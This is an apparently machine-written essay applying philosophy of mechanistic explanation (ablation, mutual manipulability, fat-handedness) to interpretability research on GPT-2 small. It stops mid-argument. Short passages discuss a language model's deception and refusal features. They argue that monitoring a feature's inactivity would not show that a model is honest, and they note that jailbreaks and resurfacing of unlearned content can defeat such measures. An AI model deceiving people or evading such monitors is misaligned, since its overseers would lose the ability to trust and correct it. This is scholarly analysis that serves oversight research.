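# Can ablation experiments establish that an internal feature constitutes a model behaviour?

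## What are ablation, a feature and constitution?

An ablation experiment disables part of a system and records how the system then behaves. Neuroscientists do this to brains by lesioning or silencing a region. Computer scientists do it to artificial neural networks by overwriting some of the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* calls ablation the simplest kind of intervention on both biological and artificial neural networks. Early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance tends to decline gradually as more units are disabled. Later researchers disabled units they suspected of doing a particular job and looked at what the network could no longer do.

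Targeted ablation is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal workings. When disabling a unit changes a behaviour, researchers in the field sometimes conclude that the behaviour consists in that unit. Philosophers of science call this relation between unit and behaviour constitution, and they disagree about what evidence would establish it.

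### How a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Training sets a transformer's parameters, and the model then uses them to compute new activations, or intermediate numbers, for each text. For every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, this vector is 768 numbers long and passes through 12 layers.

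Each layer adds two things to the vector. An attention block, which consists of several "heads" working in parallel, brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

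h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

Each component adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the input plus all the contributions so far. A researcher can therefore remove one component's contribution, leave the others at that point unchanged, and run the later layers on the altered sum.

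The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts this word, a task they called indirect object identification. A simple procedure gives the right answer by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced most of the computation to 26 attention heads. These include "name mover heads", which act at the end of the sentence and copy the remaining name towards the output.

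Their main behavioural measure was the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because words other than the two names took most of the rest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested the same model on 300 sentences of their own and counted an answer as correct only if the first word generated was exactly the right name. The model got 79.7% right. Its measured success therefore depends a good deal on what the researcher counts, and an ablation can only reveal changes in that measure.

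### What counts as a feature

The most obvious internal unit is the neuron, a single number in one of these vectors. Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, so researchers also work with directions. A direction φ is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in a vector, and the weighted sum φᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation vector h. One explanation for neurons that respond to several things is superposition, in which a network fits more features into a vector than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis, and that such neurons can arise without it.

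A sparse autoencoder finds directions without researchers deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used one with 24,576 elements for vectors of 768 numbers. Other language models then wrote a short label for each element, based on the kind of text that activates it.

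Some definitions of "feature" require more than others. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect its expression, so their definition already includes part of what an ablation is supposed to test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the activations (a direction, or several together) and treat whether it means anything as a further empirical question. The weaker definition suits an inquiry into ablation better, so here a feature is any internal unit that researchers name and intervene on, whether a neuron, a direction or a dictionary element.

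"Feature" sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and sometimes to the thing inside the network that encodes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows philosophers' terms, calling the property the content and the internal item the vehicle. An ablation acts on the vehicle, while a label such as "cryptographic keys" is a guess about the content, so the label can be wrong even when the ablation works.

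### What an ablation measures

To ablate a feature, a researcher runs the model on a text, replaces the activation a at a chosen point with a substitute a′, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the feature is a direction φ of length one and the substitute is zero, this means subtracting (φᵀh)φ from h. Zero is only one option, and the choice of substitute strongly affects which components look important, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out. They express the effect on a single input x as the difference between a behavioural measure m in the normal run and the same measure in the altered run. Averaging over a set of inputs gives the ablation effect:

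effect of a = average over x of [ m(x) − m(x | do(a = a′)) ]

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value to something it would not have taken on that input. If m is the logit difference and overwriting a head lowers its average from 3.56 to 1.56, the effect is 2. The effect would be zero if the ablation lowered the difference by 2 on half of the sentences and raised it by 2 on the other half, even though the head matters in both halves.

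An experiment by Moghadasi and Ghaderi shows why researchers intervene on a model as well as looking for correlations. They compared sentences on which GPT-2 small failed with those on which it succeeded, looking for dictionary elements that were active in one group and quiet in the other. Element 17,491 had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its label concerned cryptographic keys, but it was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those 45 sentences, against 7.5% of the rest. Subtracting the element at every token position in the 45 sentences did not improve accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This counts against the idea that a mistaken association with encryption was causing the failures, even though the element predicted them well. Millière and Buckner compare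 such predictive evidence to ripples on a pond. An observer might work out from the ripples which block letters somebody had thrown in, but the pond does not use the word for anything.

### Causes and parts

Such experiments rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. As *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) sets it out, X is causally relevant to Y if and only if one can change Y by an ideal intervention on X, which is one that changes Y only through X. Rewriting "the keys" as "a drink" in the prompt changes element 17,491 and makes the model's answers much better, but it is not an ideal intervention on the element. The new words also change many other activations, and the improvement could have come through any of them. Overwriting the element itself comes much closer to an ideal intervention.

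Knowing that X is causally relevant to Y doesn't settle whether X comes before Y or is part of it. Philosophers illustrate the difference with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when touched on the head. Receptors turn the touch into an electrical signal, the sensory neurons ALML and ALMR pass it on through other neurons, and motor neurons make the muscles drive the worm backwards. Craver and colleagues, using Wesley Salmon's terms, distinguish two ways to explain this retreat. An etiological explanation cites what led up to it, such as the touch or the evolutionary history that gave the worm its nervous system. A constitutive explanation shows which parts make up the retreat, including the firing of ALML, and how they work together. Constitutive relevance is the relation between such a part and the whole. Many parts of the worm lack this relation to the retreat because they contribute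 nothing to it.

Craver and colleagues hold that a part cannot cause its own whole, because cause and effect must be distinct events. They quote David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak the first half of it. Similarly, the rising phase of a nerve impulse causes the voltage to peak and then fall, but it does not cause the impulse, which already includes it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, add that effects depend on their causes and not the other way round, whereas on mutual manipulability, Craver's 2007 account of constitution, part and whole depend on each other. However, Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the distinction does not survive in Craver's later work, because the 2021 account reduces constitution to a kind of causal mediation.

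Wholes are also related to their parts by supervenience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums up as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The entry imagines a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must show the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because nobody can alter that arrangement without altering the paint. A network's computation likewise supervenes on its activations, because two runs of one model cannot end in different probabilities unless some activation differs between them. Different activations can still yield the same probabilities. Supervenience is weaker than constitutive relevance, because it guarantees that some part differs when the whole does, but we can't tell from it which parts matter.

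### Three senses of "behaviour"

Interpretability researchers use the word "behaviour" for at least three things, and whether a feature is a cause of a behaviour or a part of it depends on which one is meant.

A model behaviour can mean a single output, such as the word "Mary" after one particular prompt or the logit difference on that prompt. A name mover head is active earlier in the computation than the output and does not overlap with it. If overwriting the head's activation changes the output, the activation is a cause of the output in the ordinary sense.

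"Behaviour" can also mean a disposition, the model's standing tendency to complete sentences of this type with the right name. A model has its dispositions even when nobody is running it. An idle model has parameters but no activations, so an activation cannot be part of a disposition in the way that it is part of a run. Baumgartner and Casini insist on this sense for the worm. They argue that tapping its head changes the input to its locomotion, but that changing the phenomenon itself means changing how inputs map to outputs, which would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. Ablation still bears on the disposition, because overwriting the activation a on every input changes how the model maps inputs to outputs and, for practical purposes, makes it a slightly different model.

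Finally, "behaviour" can mean the process that runs from prompt to answer. Craver and colleagues (2021) use this sense. They treat the worm's response as a process, which they identify with the organised activity of the parts between input and output. The input and output lie outside the process. On this reading, the name mover's activity falls within the behaviour.

So the same event in the network can be both a cause of the output and a part of the process. The problem arises when a researcher measures an effect on outputs and reports a finding about what the process consists of. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the Mary and John task well when they knocked out any one MLP except the one in the first layer. That MLP is causally relevant to "Mary", but the drop in performance doesn't show whether it is part of indirect object identification. The drop would be the same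 if the MLP only did preparatory work that nearly every task needs, in which case it would belong to this task about as much as oxygen belongs to the worm's retreat.

The answer matters much more for a behaviour like deception. If ablating a feature makes a model give fewer deceptive answers on a set of test prompts, it is fair to report that the feature affects deception for those prompts and that substitute value. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar case, a model's refusal of harmful requests. If setting an activation changes the refusals, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

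The claim "this feature is the model's deceiving" would justify far more. A developer could monitor the feature and treat its inactivity as a sign of honesty, or delete it and expect the deception to stop. An effect on test prompts doesn't justify either inference, because the feature might encode, say, whether the user can check the answer. Removing it could well reduce deception on prompts where that matters but leave the model free to deceive on others. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only structure that represents refusal, or capture all of it.

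An intermediate claim is that the feature is one constituent of deceiving, as ALML is one constituent of the worm's response. This is a stronger claim than that the feature has an effect. It still would not justify inferring that a model is honest because the feature is inactive, since a process with redundant parts can run without one of them.

All of these claims assume that researchers can tell when a model is deceiving. A few lines of code can check whether an answer to the Mary and John task is right, but Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether frontier models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

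## What must experiments show under mutual manipulability?

When performance drops after an ablation, the ablated unit may be part of the behaviour or only a background condition for it. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with lesions. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) therefore accept a deficit after a lesion only as prima facie evidence that the lesioned component belongs to the mechanism. Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes that a part and its behaviour should also be mutually manipulable, meaning that experimenters can change the behaviour by changing the part and change the part by changing the behaviour.

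### Craver's criterion

Craver writes S for a whole system and ψ-ing for what it does, X for a component and φ-ing for what the component does. In the roundworm, S is the worm, ψ-ing is its retreat from a touch, X could be the neuron ALML, and φ-ing would be the neuron's firing. In GPT-2 small, ψ-ing could be completing the Mary and John sentence, with a name mover head as X and its copying of "Mary" as φ-ing. Craver and colleagues restate the 2007 criterion as three conditions that together suffice for constitutive relevance:

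- Parthood: X is part of S.
- Bottom-up: in the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Top-down: in the same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Two formal clauses then express the bottom-up and top-down conditions in terms of Woodward's ideal interventions:

CR1: when an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).

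CR2: when an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

The functions f and g describe how one quantity varies with the other. Neither can be constant, because each condition requires that some change in one quantity change the other. If φ is the strength of a name mover's output and ψ is the logit difference, an ablation compares two points on the curve f.

Baumgartner and Casini's *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017) illustrates the two directions with a cruising car. If the driver's foot comes off the accelerator, the engine slows and so does the car. If something adds friction to the car's movement, the engine works harder. The engine therefore counts as a constituent of the cruise, while the ashtray passes neither test. Baumgartner and Casini argue that no ideal intervention can satisfy CR2, the top-down condition, because anything that changes a behaviour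 also changes some of its parts. Experimenters can and do still run a looser version of the top-down test.

### Why Craver wants both directions

Some things change whenever a behaviour occurs but contribute nothing to it. Craver calls them sterile effects or mere correlates, and his example is blood flow. When a person performs a cognitive task, blood flow increases in parts of the brain, and MRI scanners can detect this. Baumgartner and Casini quote Craver's reason for leaving the increase out of the mechanism, which is that preventing it would not prevent the person from performing the task. The increase therefore passes the top-down test but fails the bottom-up one.

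The example works only for the *increase* in blood flow. Cutting off the blood would stop the task, so a researcher who described the component as "blood flow" and changed it drastically enough would reach the opposite conclusion. Ablation can lead to the same mistake when the unit's replacement value is far from any value it takes during the behaviour. Craver's 2021 successor to the criterion, matched interlevel experiments, adds a matching condition to prevent this.

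The top-down test excludes background conditions. In word-stem completion, people see the first few letters of a word and supply the rest. Nobody can do this without a heartbeat, so the heart passes the bottom-up test. But starting the task barely changes the heartbeat, so the heart fails the top-down test. Craver therefore treats the heartbeat as a background condition of word-stem completion.

### Three experiments and their network counterparts

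Craver distinguishes three kinds of interlevel experiment. One is the inhibition experiment, and ablation is its counterpart in a network. In the worm, researchers silence ALML, touch the worm's head and see whether it still retreats.

In a stimulation experiment, researchers deliver current to ALML and see whether the worm backs away without being touched. The corresponding procedures in networks are steering and activation patching. In steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt that would not normally produce the behaviour. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't. Patching at least uses a value that the component takes on some real input, whereas researchers can make a steering vector any length. Both procedures provide evidence that ablation can't provide,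 because many kinds of damage will stop a behaviour but far fewer interventions will produce it.

In an activation experiment, researchers touch the worm's head and record from ALML as the worm retreats. In humans, the usual version is brain imaging during a task. In a network, researchers run the model on prompts that produce the behaviour and compare its activations with those on control prompts that don't. A difference in activations is weak evidence on its own, since an activation can predict a behaviour without affecting it, as the "cryptographic keys" element did.

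Ablation is therefore only one of the three experiments. Craver's wording allows either inhibition or stimulation to satisfy the bottom-up condition, so an ablation can meet that condition on its own, but it does not test the top-down condition. This matters if Williams and colleagues are right that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. Williams and colleagues note that researchers often infer a component's role by ablating, patching or steering it and observing what the model does, and all of these are bottom-up experiments.

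Researchers could easily add a recording, since they can read every activation in a network, but the recording test is too easy to pass. Changing one word of a prompt alters nearly every activation from that word onwards, at least slightly, whereas a touch on the head leaves much of the worm unchanged. If the first-layer MLP in GPT-2 small does only preparatory work, its activations will still vary with the prompt, so it would pass both tests, even though the top-down test is meant to exclude such background conditions. Closely matched control prompts help, such as sentences with three different names, none of them repeated, but the verdict then depends heavily on which controls the researcher chooses.

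### Is mutual manipulability necessary as well as sufficient?

Everyone in the debate reads Craver as saying that a part that meets all three conditions is constitutively relevant, but they disagree about parts that meet only some of them. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, state the criterion with "if, and only if", and so do Baumgartner and Casini. They rely on a passage in which Craver gives one sufficient condition for relevance and another for irrelevance, and they take the two together as a complete definition.

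Craver and colleagues answer in a footnote that sets the dispute out in propositional logic. Let R mean that the part is constitutively relevant, B that manipulating the part changes the behaviour, and T that manipulating the behaviour changes the part. Both sides accept that passing both tests suffices:

(B ∧ T) → R

On the critics' reading, failing either test suffices for irrelevance:

¬(B ∧ T) → ¬R

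This is equivalent to R → (B ∧ T), so the two formulas together yield R ↔ (B ∧ T), a necessary and sufficient condition. Craver and colleagues reply that the critics have put the negation in the wrong place. According to them, the book says only that failing *both* tests suffices for irrelevance:

(¬B ∧ ¬T) → ¬R

That is equivalent to R → (B ∨ T), which is weaker. A constituent must pass at least one test, and a part that passes both is a constituent. If a part passes exactly one, nothing follows. The two readings agree about parts that pass both tests or neither, and they come apart on mixed results:

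| Does changing the part change the behaviour? (B) | Does changing the behaviour change the part? (T) | Necessary and sufficient | Sufficient only | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Constituent | Constituent | ALML in the worm's retreat |
| Yes | No | Not a constituent | Undetermined | Heartbeat in word-stem completion |
| No | Yes | Not a constituent | Undetermined | Increased blood flow during a task |
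| No | No | Not a constituent | Not a constituent | Ashtray in a cruising car |

The wording better supports Craver and colleagues. The sentence about irrelevance joins the two failures with "and", and the book repeatedly calls the criterion sufficient. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) reply that the footnote itself concedes a necessary condition. It does, but that condition is B ∨ T, which does not entail a biconditional.

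Their stronger argument is based on how Craver uses the criterion. He rules out the increase in blood flow, which passes one test and fails the other. On the sufficient-only reading, that mixed result would not justify ruling it out. Craver also wanted good explanations to describe all and only the relevant components, which requires a way to exclude the rest. So the book's use of the criterion supports the other reading, even though the key sentence supports the sufficient-only one.

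Suppose that ablating a feature changes a behaviour but the top-down test fails. If mutual manipulability is necessary as well as sufficient for constitution, the feature is not a constituent and is probably a background condition. If mutual manipulability is only sufficient, the feature may still be a constituent, and researchers need some other kind of evidence to decide.

Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver has changed position on parts that a behaviour needs but does not change. Craver's 2007 book excluded the heartbeat, which fits this pattern, whereas Craver and colleagues count the bottom bracket of a bicycle as a component of the mechanism. The bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle, but pedalling does not change the bracket. A network's parameters are like the bracket. They stay fixed while the model runs,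 so no prompt can change them, and a test that relies on prompting can never identify them as constituents.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), which studies how models pick up behaviour from training examples that warn against it, describes a network case similar to the blood flow example. Four dictionary elements were unusually active in the contexts of interest. Clamping them to zero left the rate of the unwanted behaviour at 88%, and multiplying them by two or five had no significant effect either. On the necessary-and-sufficient reading, these elements would not count as part of the mechanism. The paper instead concludes that redundant pathways made up for the missing elements. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) while holding the same elements at zero brought the rate down to 0%, though that figure alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from the clamping and how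 much from the extra training.

One failed experiment would not establish ¬B. As Baumgartner and Gebharter note, B is the claim that some possible intervention on the part would change the behaviour, so ¬B means that no possible intervention on it would. Researchers can support ¬B only by induction from many failed experiments or by a theoretical argument. The same holds for ¬T.

The dispute doesn't matter in the most common situation in interpretability, where an ablation has an effect and nobody has run a top-down test, because B alone doesn't imply R on either reading.

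### Training the behaviour away

Craver mentions a fourth kind of experiment, the deprivation experiment, in which researchers inhibit the behaviour of the whole and look for changes in the parts. He sets these experiments aside because they are rare in neuroscience, but they are much easier to do with networks. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an unsigned web page, suggests fine-tuning a model until it can no longer do the Mary and John task and then checking whether the name mover heads have lost their copying structure. Such a test also partly answers Baumgartner and Casini's complaint that tapping the worm's head changes only the input to its locomotion, because fine-tuning changes how the model maps inputs to outputs.

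Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, ran experiments very close to this on GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned it on corrupted versions of the task and then traced the circuit again. In one version the correct answer was always the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the average logit difference had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. The name mover heads had also changed. Head 9 in layer 9, which used to raise the score of the name that occurs once, now lowered that score and raised the score of the repeated name. The "negative name movers", heads that had originally lowered the score of the name that occurs once, now lowered the score of the repeated name instead.

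These results support the view that the name movers are constituents, but the training taught the model the opposite task as well as removing the original behaviour. A difference of −11.06 makes the repeated name about 60,000 times as probable as the other. The model still had to find the names and tell which one occurred twice. The heads may have changed because the model learned the new behaviour, and might not have changed if it had only lost the old one.

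In another corrupted dataset, which comes closer to plain removal, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the answer with a random name that did not occur in the sentence. After three epochs, they gave the model a sentence whose correct answer was "Mary". "Mary" scored 21.70, barely ahead of "Elizabeth" at 21.40 and "Melissa" at 21.34, neither of which was in the sentence. The name movers had completely lost their ability to copy the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name and now steered them away from both names. Because "Mary" was still the top answer, the behaviour survived the change in the component on this prompt if the measure is whether the model ranks the right name first. Measured by the margin over other names, the behaviour collapsed along with the component.

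The opposite manipulation, fine-tuning on the correct task, gave a matching result. It raised the average logit difference to 11.56 after three epochs and 26.83 after a hundred. The heads of the original circuit, including the negative name movers, grew stronger. Some new heads joined the circuit, and one backup head, which normally takes over only when researchers ablate the name movers, began to act as a name mover. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted models on correct data, the original mechanism returned. They found the same overall pattern in a second task, in which the model has to produce a number larger than the one it was given.

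Fine-tuning can in principle alter every parameter, so it matters where the changes end up. Chhabra and colleagues copied attention patterns, the weights that a head gives to earlier words, from the corrupted model into the original one. The heads with the largest effects were mostly those of the original circuit. They also report that the mechanisms of the MLP layers did not change during fine-tuning. The first-layer MLP, which passes the recording test too easily, therefore meets only half of the training test: ablating it harms the task, but corrupting the task doesn't change its mechanism. On the necessary-and-sufficient reading, it is not a constituent of indirect object identification, which fits the suspicion that it does general preparatory work. Its status is still open on the sufficient-only reading.

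An unchanged component is weaker evidence than this suggests, because training can hide a behaviour without removing what produces it. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's forgetting is often suppression near the output, and that apparently unlearned content can return after harmless further fine-tuning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", warns that knowledge may resurface under paraphrase after a model has stopped reproducing it directly. A genuine constituent could therefore survive the training intact and fail the top-down test. The quick recovery of the name movers hints that even a visibly changed component may not be gone.

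A changed component is ambiguous too, because training alters whichever parameters most readily reduce the error, and some of those could belong to background conditions. Researchers could check this by training away an unrelated behaviour and seeing whether the same heads change, a training version of the neuropsychologist's double dissociation. Even then, they would not have intervened on the behaviour and observed the effect on the heads, because fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only by changing its parameters.

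## Why are interventions on a whole behaviour fat-handed?

Fine-tuning cannot change the name mover heads by first changing the behaviour. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that all top-down experiments have this limitation, including those on brains and plants, because anything that changes a whole behaviour also changes some part of it by a separate route. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it reaches its effect along two or more causal paths. If interventions on wholes are always fat-handed, mutual manipulability requires experiments that nobody could perform.

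### Woodward's conditions and the mimosa

Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention has four conditions. For I to be an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I causes X.
- I acts as a switch, so that X no longer depends on its other causes.
- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y along a path that avoids X.

An ablation can come close to meeting all four conditions when Y is the model's output. Suppose X is a name mover head's activation and Y is the logit difference. The researcher sets the activation, the substitute value replaces whatever the earlier layers computed, and the change can reach the logits only through the head. The independence condition holds unless, for example, the researcher ablates the head only on the harder sentences.

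The top-down half of mutual manipulability requires an ideal intervention on the whole behaviour ψ with respect to a part's activity φ. Baumgartner and Gebharter combine Woodward's conditions for such an intervention with two assumptions that most philosophers of mechanism accept. The first is supervenience, which means that ψ cannot change unless at least one of its constituents changes too. The second is that constitution is not a kind of causation, so no causal arrow runs between a whole and its constituents.

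Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells in the leaf, the pressure inside those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. Let ψ be the folding and φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be these three events. They derive a contradiction from the assumption that the three events are constituents of the folding.

If mutual manipulability is correct, then for each of these events there must be an ideal intervention I on the folding that also changes the event. By definition, I causes ψ. By supervenience, whenever I changes ψ, at least one of the three events changes as well. Call it φⱼ. On Woodward's theory, if one can change φⱼ by changing I, then I is a cause of φⱼ. So I causes both the folding and φⱼ, which leaves three possible structures:

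- (A) I → ψ → φⱼ, in which the whole causes its part.
- (B) I → φⱼ → ψ, in which the part causes its whole.
- (C) ψ ← I → φⱼ, in which I causes each of them separately.

Because constitution is not causal, (A) and (B) are impossible. That leaves (C), where I reaches φⱼ by a path that does not go through ψ, so I is not an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to φⱼ. The intervention might still be ideal with respect to an event that did not change, but then it provides no evidence that this event depends on the folding. Touching a mimosa fits (C), because the touch causes both the folding and the potassium release, and does not cause the release by way of the folding.

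The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to mimosas, so it applies to any whole that supervenes on its parts. If mutual manipulability is necessary and sufficient for constitution, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read it, then nothing constitutes anything, and no neuron would be a constituent of any behaviour. They take this to refute the criterion, at least when it is combined with Woodward's original theory. On Craver's own reading, the criterion is only sufficient, and the result is weaker. Because no part could ever pass the top-down test, the status of a part that passes the bottom-up test would always remain undetermined.

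### How far the proof reaches

This first proof concerns only top-down interventions. In a footnote, Baumgartner and Gebharter allow that ideal bottom-up interventions may exist, because supervenience runs one way. The folding cannot change unless some part changes, but a part can change while the folding stays the same. A mimosa might lose slightly more potassium and fold exactly as before. Such an intervention leaves the behaviour unchanged, however, and mutual manipulability requires one that changes it. In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini drew the stronger conclusion that any cause of a part that also changes the whole must affect the whole by a separate path, because the part cannot cause the whole.

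How much this matters for ablation depends on what "behaviour" means. If it means the output, ablating a name mover head can be an ideal intervention, so the fat-handedness argument does not challenge the finding that the head affects the output. The argument does challenge the further claim that the head is part of the process from prompt to answer. Overwriting the head changes that process too, but the head's activity cannot cause this change because it is part of the process.

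The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts both mutual manipulability and Woodward's theory, and gives up the assumption that constitution is not causal. Structures (A) and (B) become possible, and parts can satisfy the criterion. But as Baumgartner and Gebharter point out, each constituent and its whole would then cause each other, instantaneously and while overlapping in space and time. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel mentions a standard objection to such loops, that they would allow something to be a cause of its own cause. Even if Leuridan is right, an ablation would establish at most one of the two causal directions.

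### Two models that predict the same data

Woodward later relaxed his definition of an intervention to deal with supervenience, so that an intervention on X with respect to Y may also affect Y through something on which X supervenes. Touching the mimosa then counts as an intervention on the folding, even though the touch also affects the cells by a separate path. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that this produces a new contradiction. Under Woodward's matching definition of causation, the folding and the potassium release cause each other, although constitution is not supposed to be causal. They remove the contradiction by adding the condition that X causes Y only if some intervention can change X at one time and Y at a strictly later time. Changes in the folding overlap in time with changes in its constituents, so neither causes the other.

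Mutual manipulability is now consistent, and parts can satisfy it. But every intervention that satisfies it, whether bottom-up or top-down, is a common cause of changes in the part and the whole. A common cause can make two things change together even when neither depends on the other. For example, putting "the keys" in GPT-2 small's prompt activates element 17,491 and also makes the model fail, but subtracting the element did not repair the failures.

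Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore compare two models of an experiment in which I changes both φ and ψ:

With constitution: I → φ, I → ψ, and φ is a constituent of ψ.

Without constitution: I → φ and I → ψ.

Suppose a researcher overwrites an attention head and the process of finding the right name changes. The head may be part of that process, or the overwriting may have disturbed the process by another route, for example because the overwritten activation also carried a second feature. Both explanations predict the same correlations, so no single ablation can decide between them. Repeating the ablation on more sentences only gives a better estimate of an effect that both explanations predict.

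Baumgartner and Casini point out that causal claims are different in this respect. A cause and its effect are separate, so a researcher can in principle change the cause while holding the effect's other causes fixed, and see what happens. The researcher can even suppress the effect after the cause has occurred. Nobody can isolate a constituent from its whole in this way. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that there can be no crucial experiment for constitution, even under ideal conditions.

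### Is this kind of fat-handedness harmless?

Some critics doubt that there are two paths. In a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini argues that a part is not distinct enough from its whole to have a causal path of its own. Someone who pushes a cart full of groceries moves the cart and the groceries with the same push. Krickel replies in the comments that causal paths, on Woodward's theory, run between variables, so two different variables make two different paths. Piccinini also complains that Craver's critics rely on Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention when Craver's book supplies its own. Baumgartner and Gebharter had already addressed this in a footnote citing Leuridan's demonstration that every intervention that meets Craver's definition also meets Woodward's.

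Woodward objects to the term "common cause". He reserves it for causes whose effects can be held fixed independently of each other, which supervenience rules out for a whole and its parts. In 2025 Baumgartner and Casini replied that readers may say "two-path cause" instead, since the argument needs only two different paths. That is a fair answer for the first proof, but the comparison of the two models is more vulnerable to Woodward's objection because it treats a cause of part and whole like any other source of confounding.

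Craver and colleagues dispute this point by distinguishing two kinds of fat-handedness. An intervention is de facto fat-handed if it happens to change two variables, each of which could have produced the effect independently. For example, if a drug kills bacteria and lowers fever, and the patient's appetite returns, we can't tell which of the two changes was responsible. An intervention on a whole is fat-handed by metaphysical necessity, because the whole can't change unless some part of it changes. The whole and the part are then not independent candidate causes, and Craver and colleagues say that fat-handedness itself is not the problem.

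Their distinction works well for an accepted constituent but less well for a candidate, because researchers do not yet know whether the candidate changes with the whole by necessity or by accident. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel) raises the same difficulty for a version of mutual manipulability based on Woodward's relaxed definition. Researchers must already know that the whole supervenes on the part to know that a common cause of both qualifies as an intervention.

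The two kinds of fat-handedness occur together in a network. Changing a name in the prompt changes how the model arrives at its answer, so it must change some constituent of that process. It also happens to change thousands of other activations, and we cannot tell from a recording which changes were necessary.

### From the fat-handedness criterion to no de-coupling

Baumgartner and Gebharter's remedy is to treat repeated failures to change the whole without changing its parts as evidence of constitution. Suppose researchers keep finding new ways to change ψ, and each also changes some member of a certain set of parts. The model without constitution can fit these results, but it does not explain why nobody has found a cause that changes ψ alone. If the parts are constituents, such a cause cannot exist, so the argument for constitution is an inference to the best explanation, or abduction.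 The fat-handedness criterion requires every intervention on ψ to be a common cause of ψ and at least one member of the set. Parts that meet this criterion and are also mutually manipulable with the whole under the relaxed definition count as constituents.

Krickel objects that the criterion is too permissive. Smashing a moving car with a huge hammer stops the car and breaks the windshield. The windshield is not a constituent of the driving, but a set containing the engine and wheels still meets the criterion when the windshield is added, because every cause of the driving affects at least one member.

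Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how levels are related without causation between them. On Krickel's reconstruction, Romero adds that every intervention on a constituent must change the whole. This excludes the windshield, since one can break a windshield without stopping the car. But it also excludes many real constituents, because they can vary without affecting the whole. For example, a name mover's output could fall a little and "Mary" would still score higher than "John".

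Baumgartner and Casini's no de-coupling theory, or NDC, deals with the windshield by banning redundant members. In the version that Baumgartner and Casini gave in 2025, φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V that contains ψ and a subset Φ, with φ₁ in Φ, such that:

- Parthood: whatever the members of Φ jointly do is a spatiotemporal part of ψ.
- Coupling: within V, nothing causes ψ without also causing, by a separate path, a change in some member of Φ.
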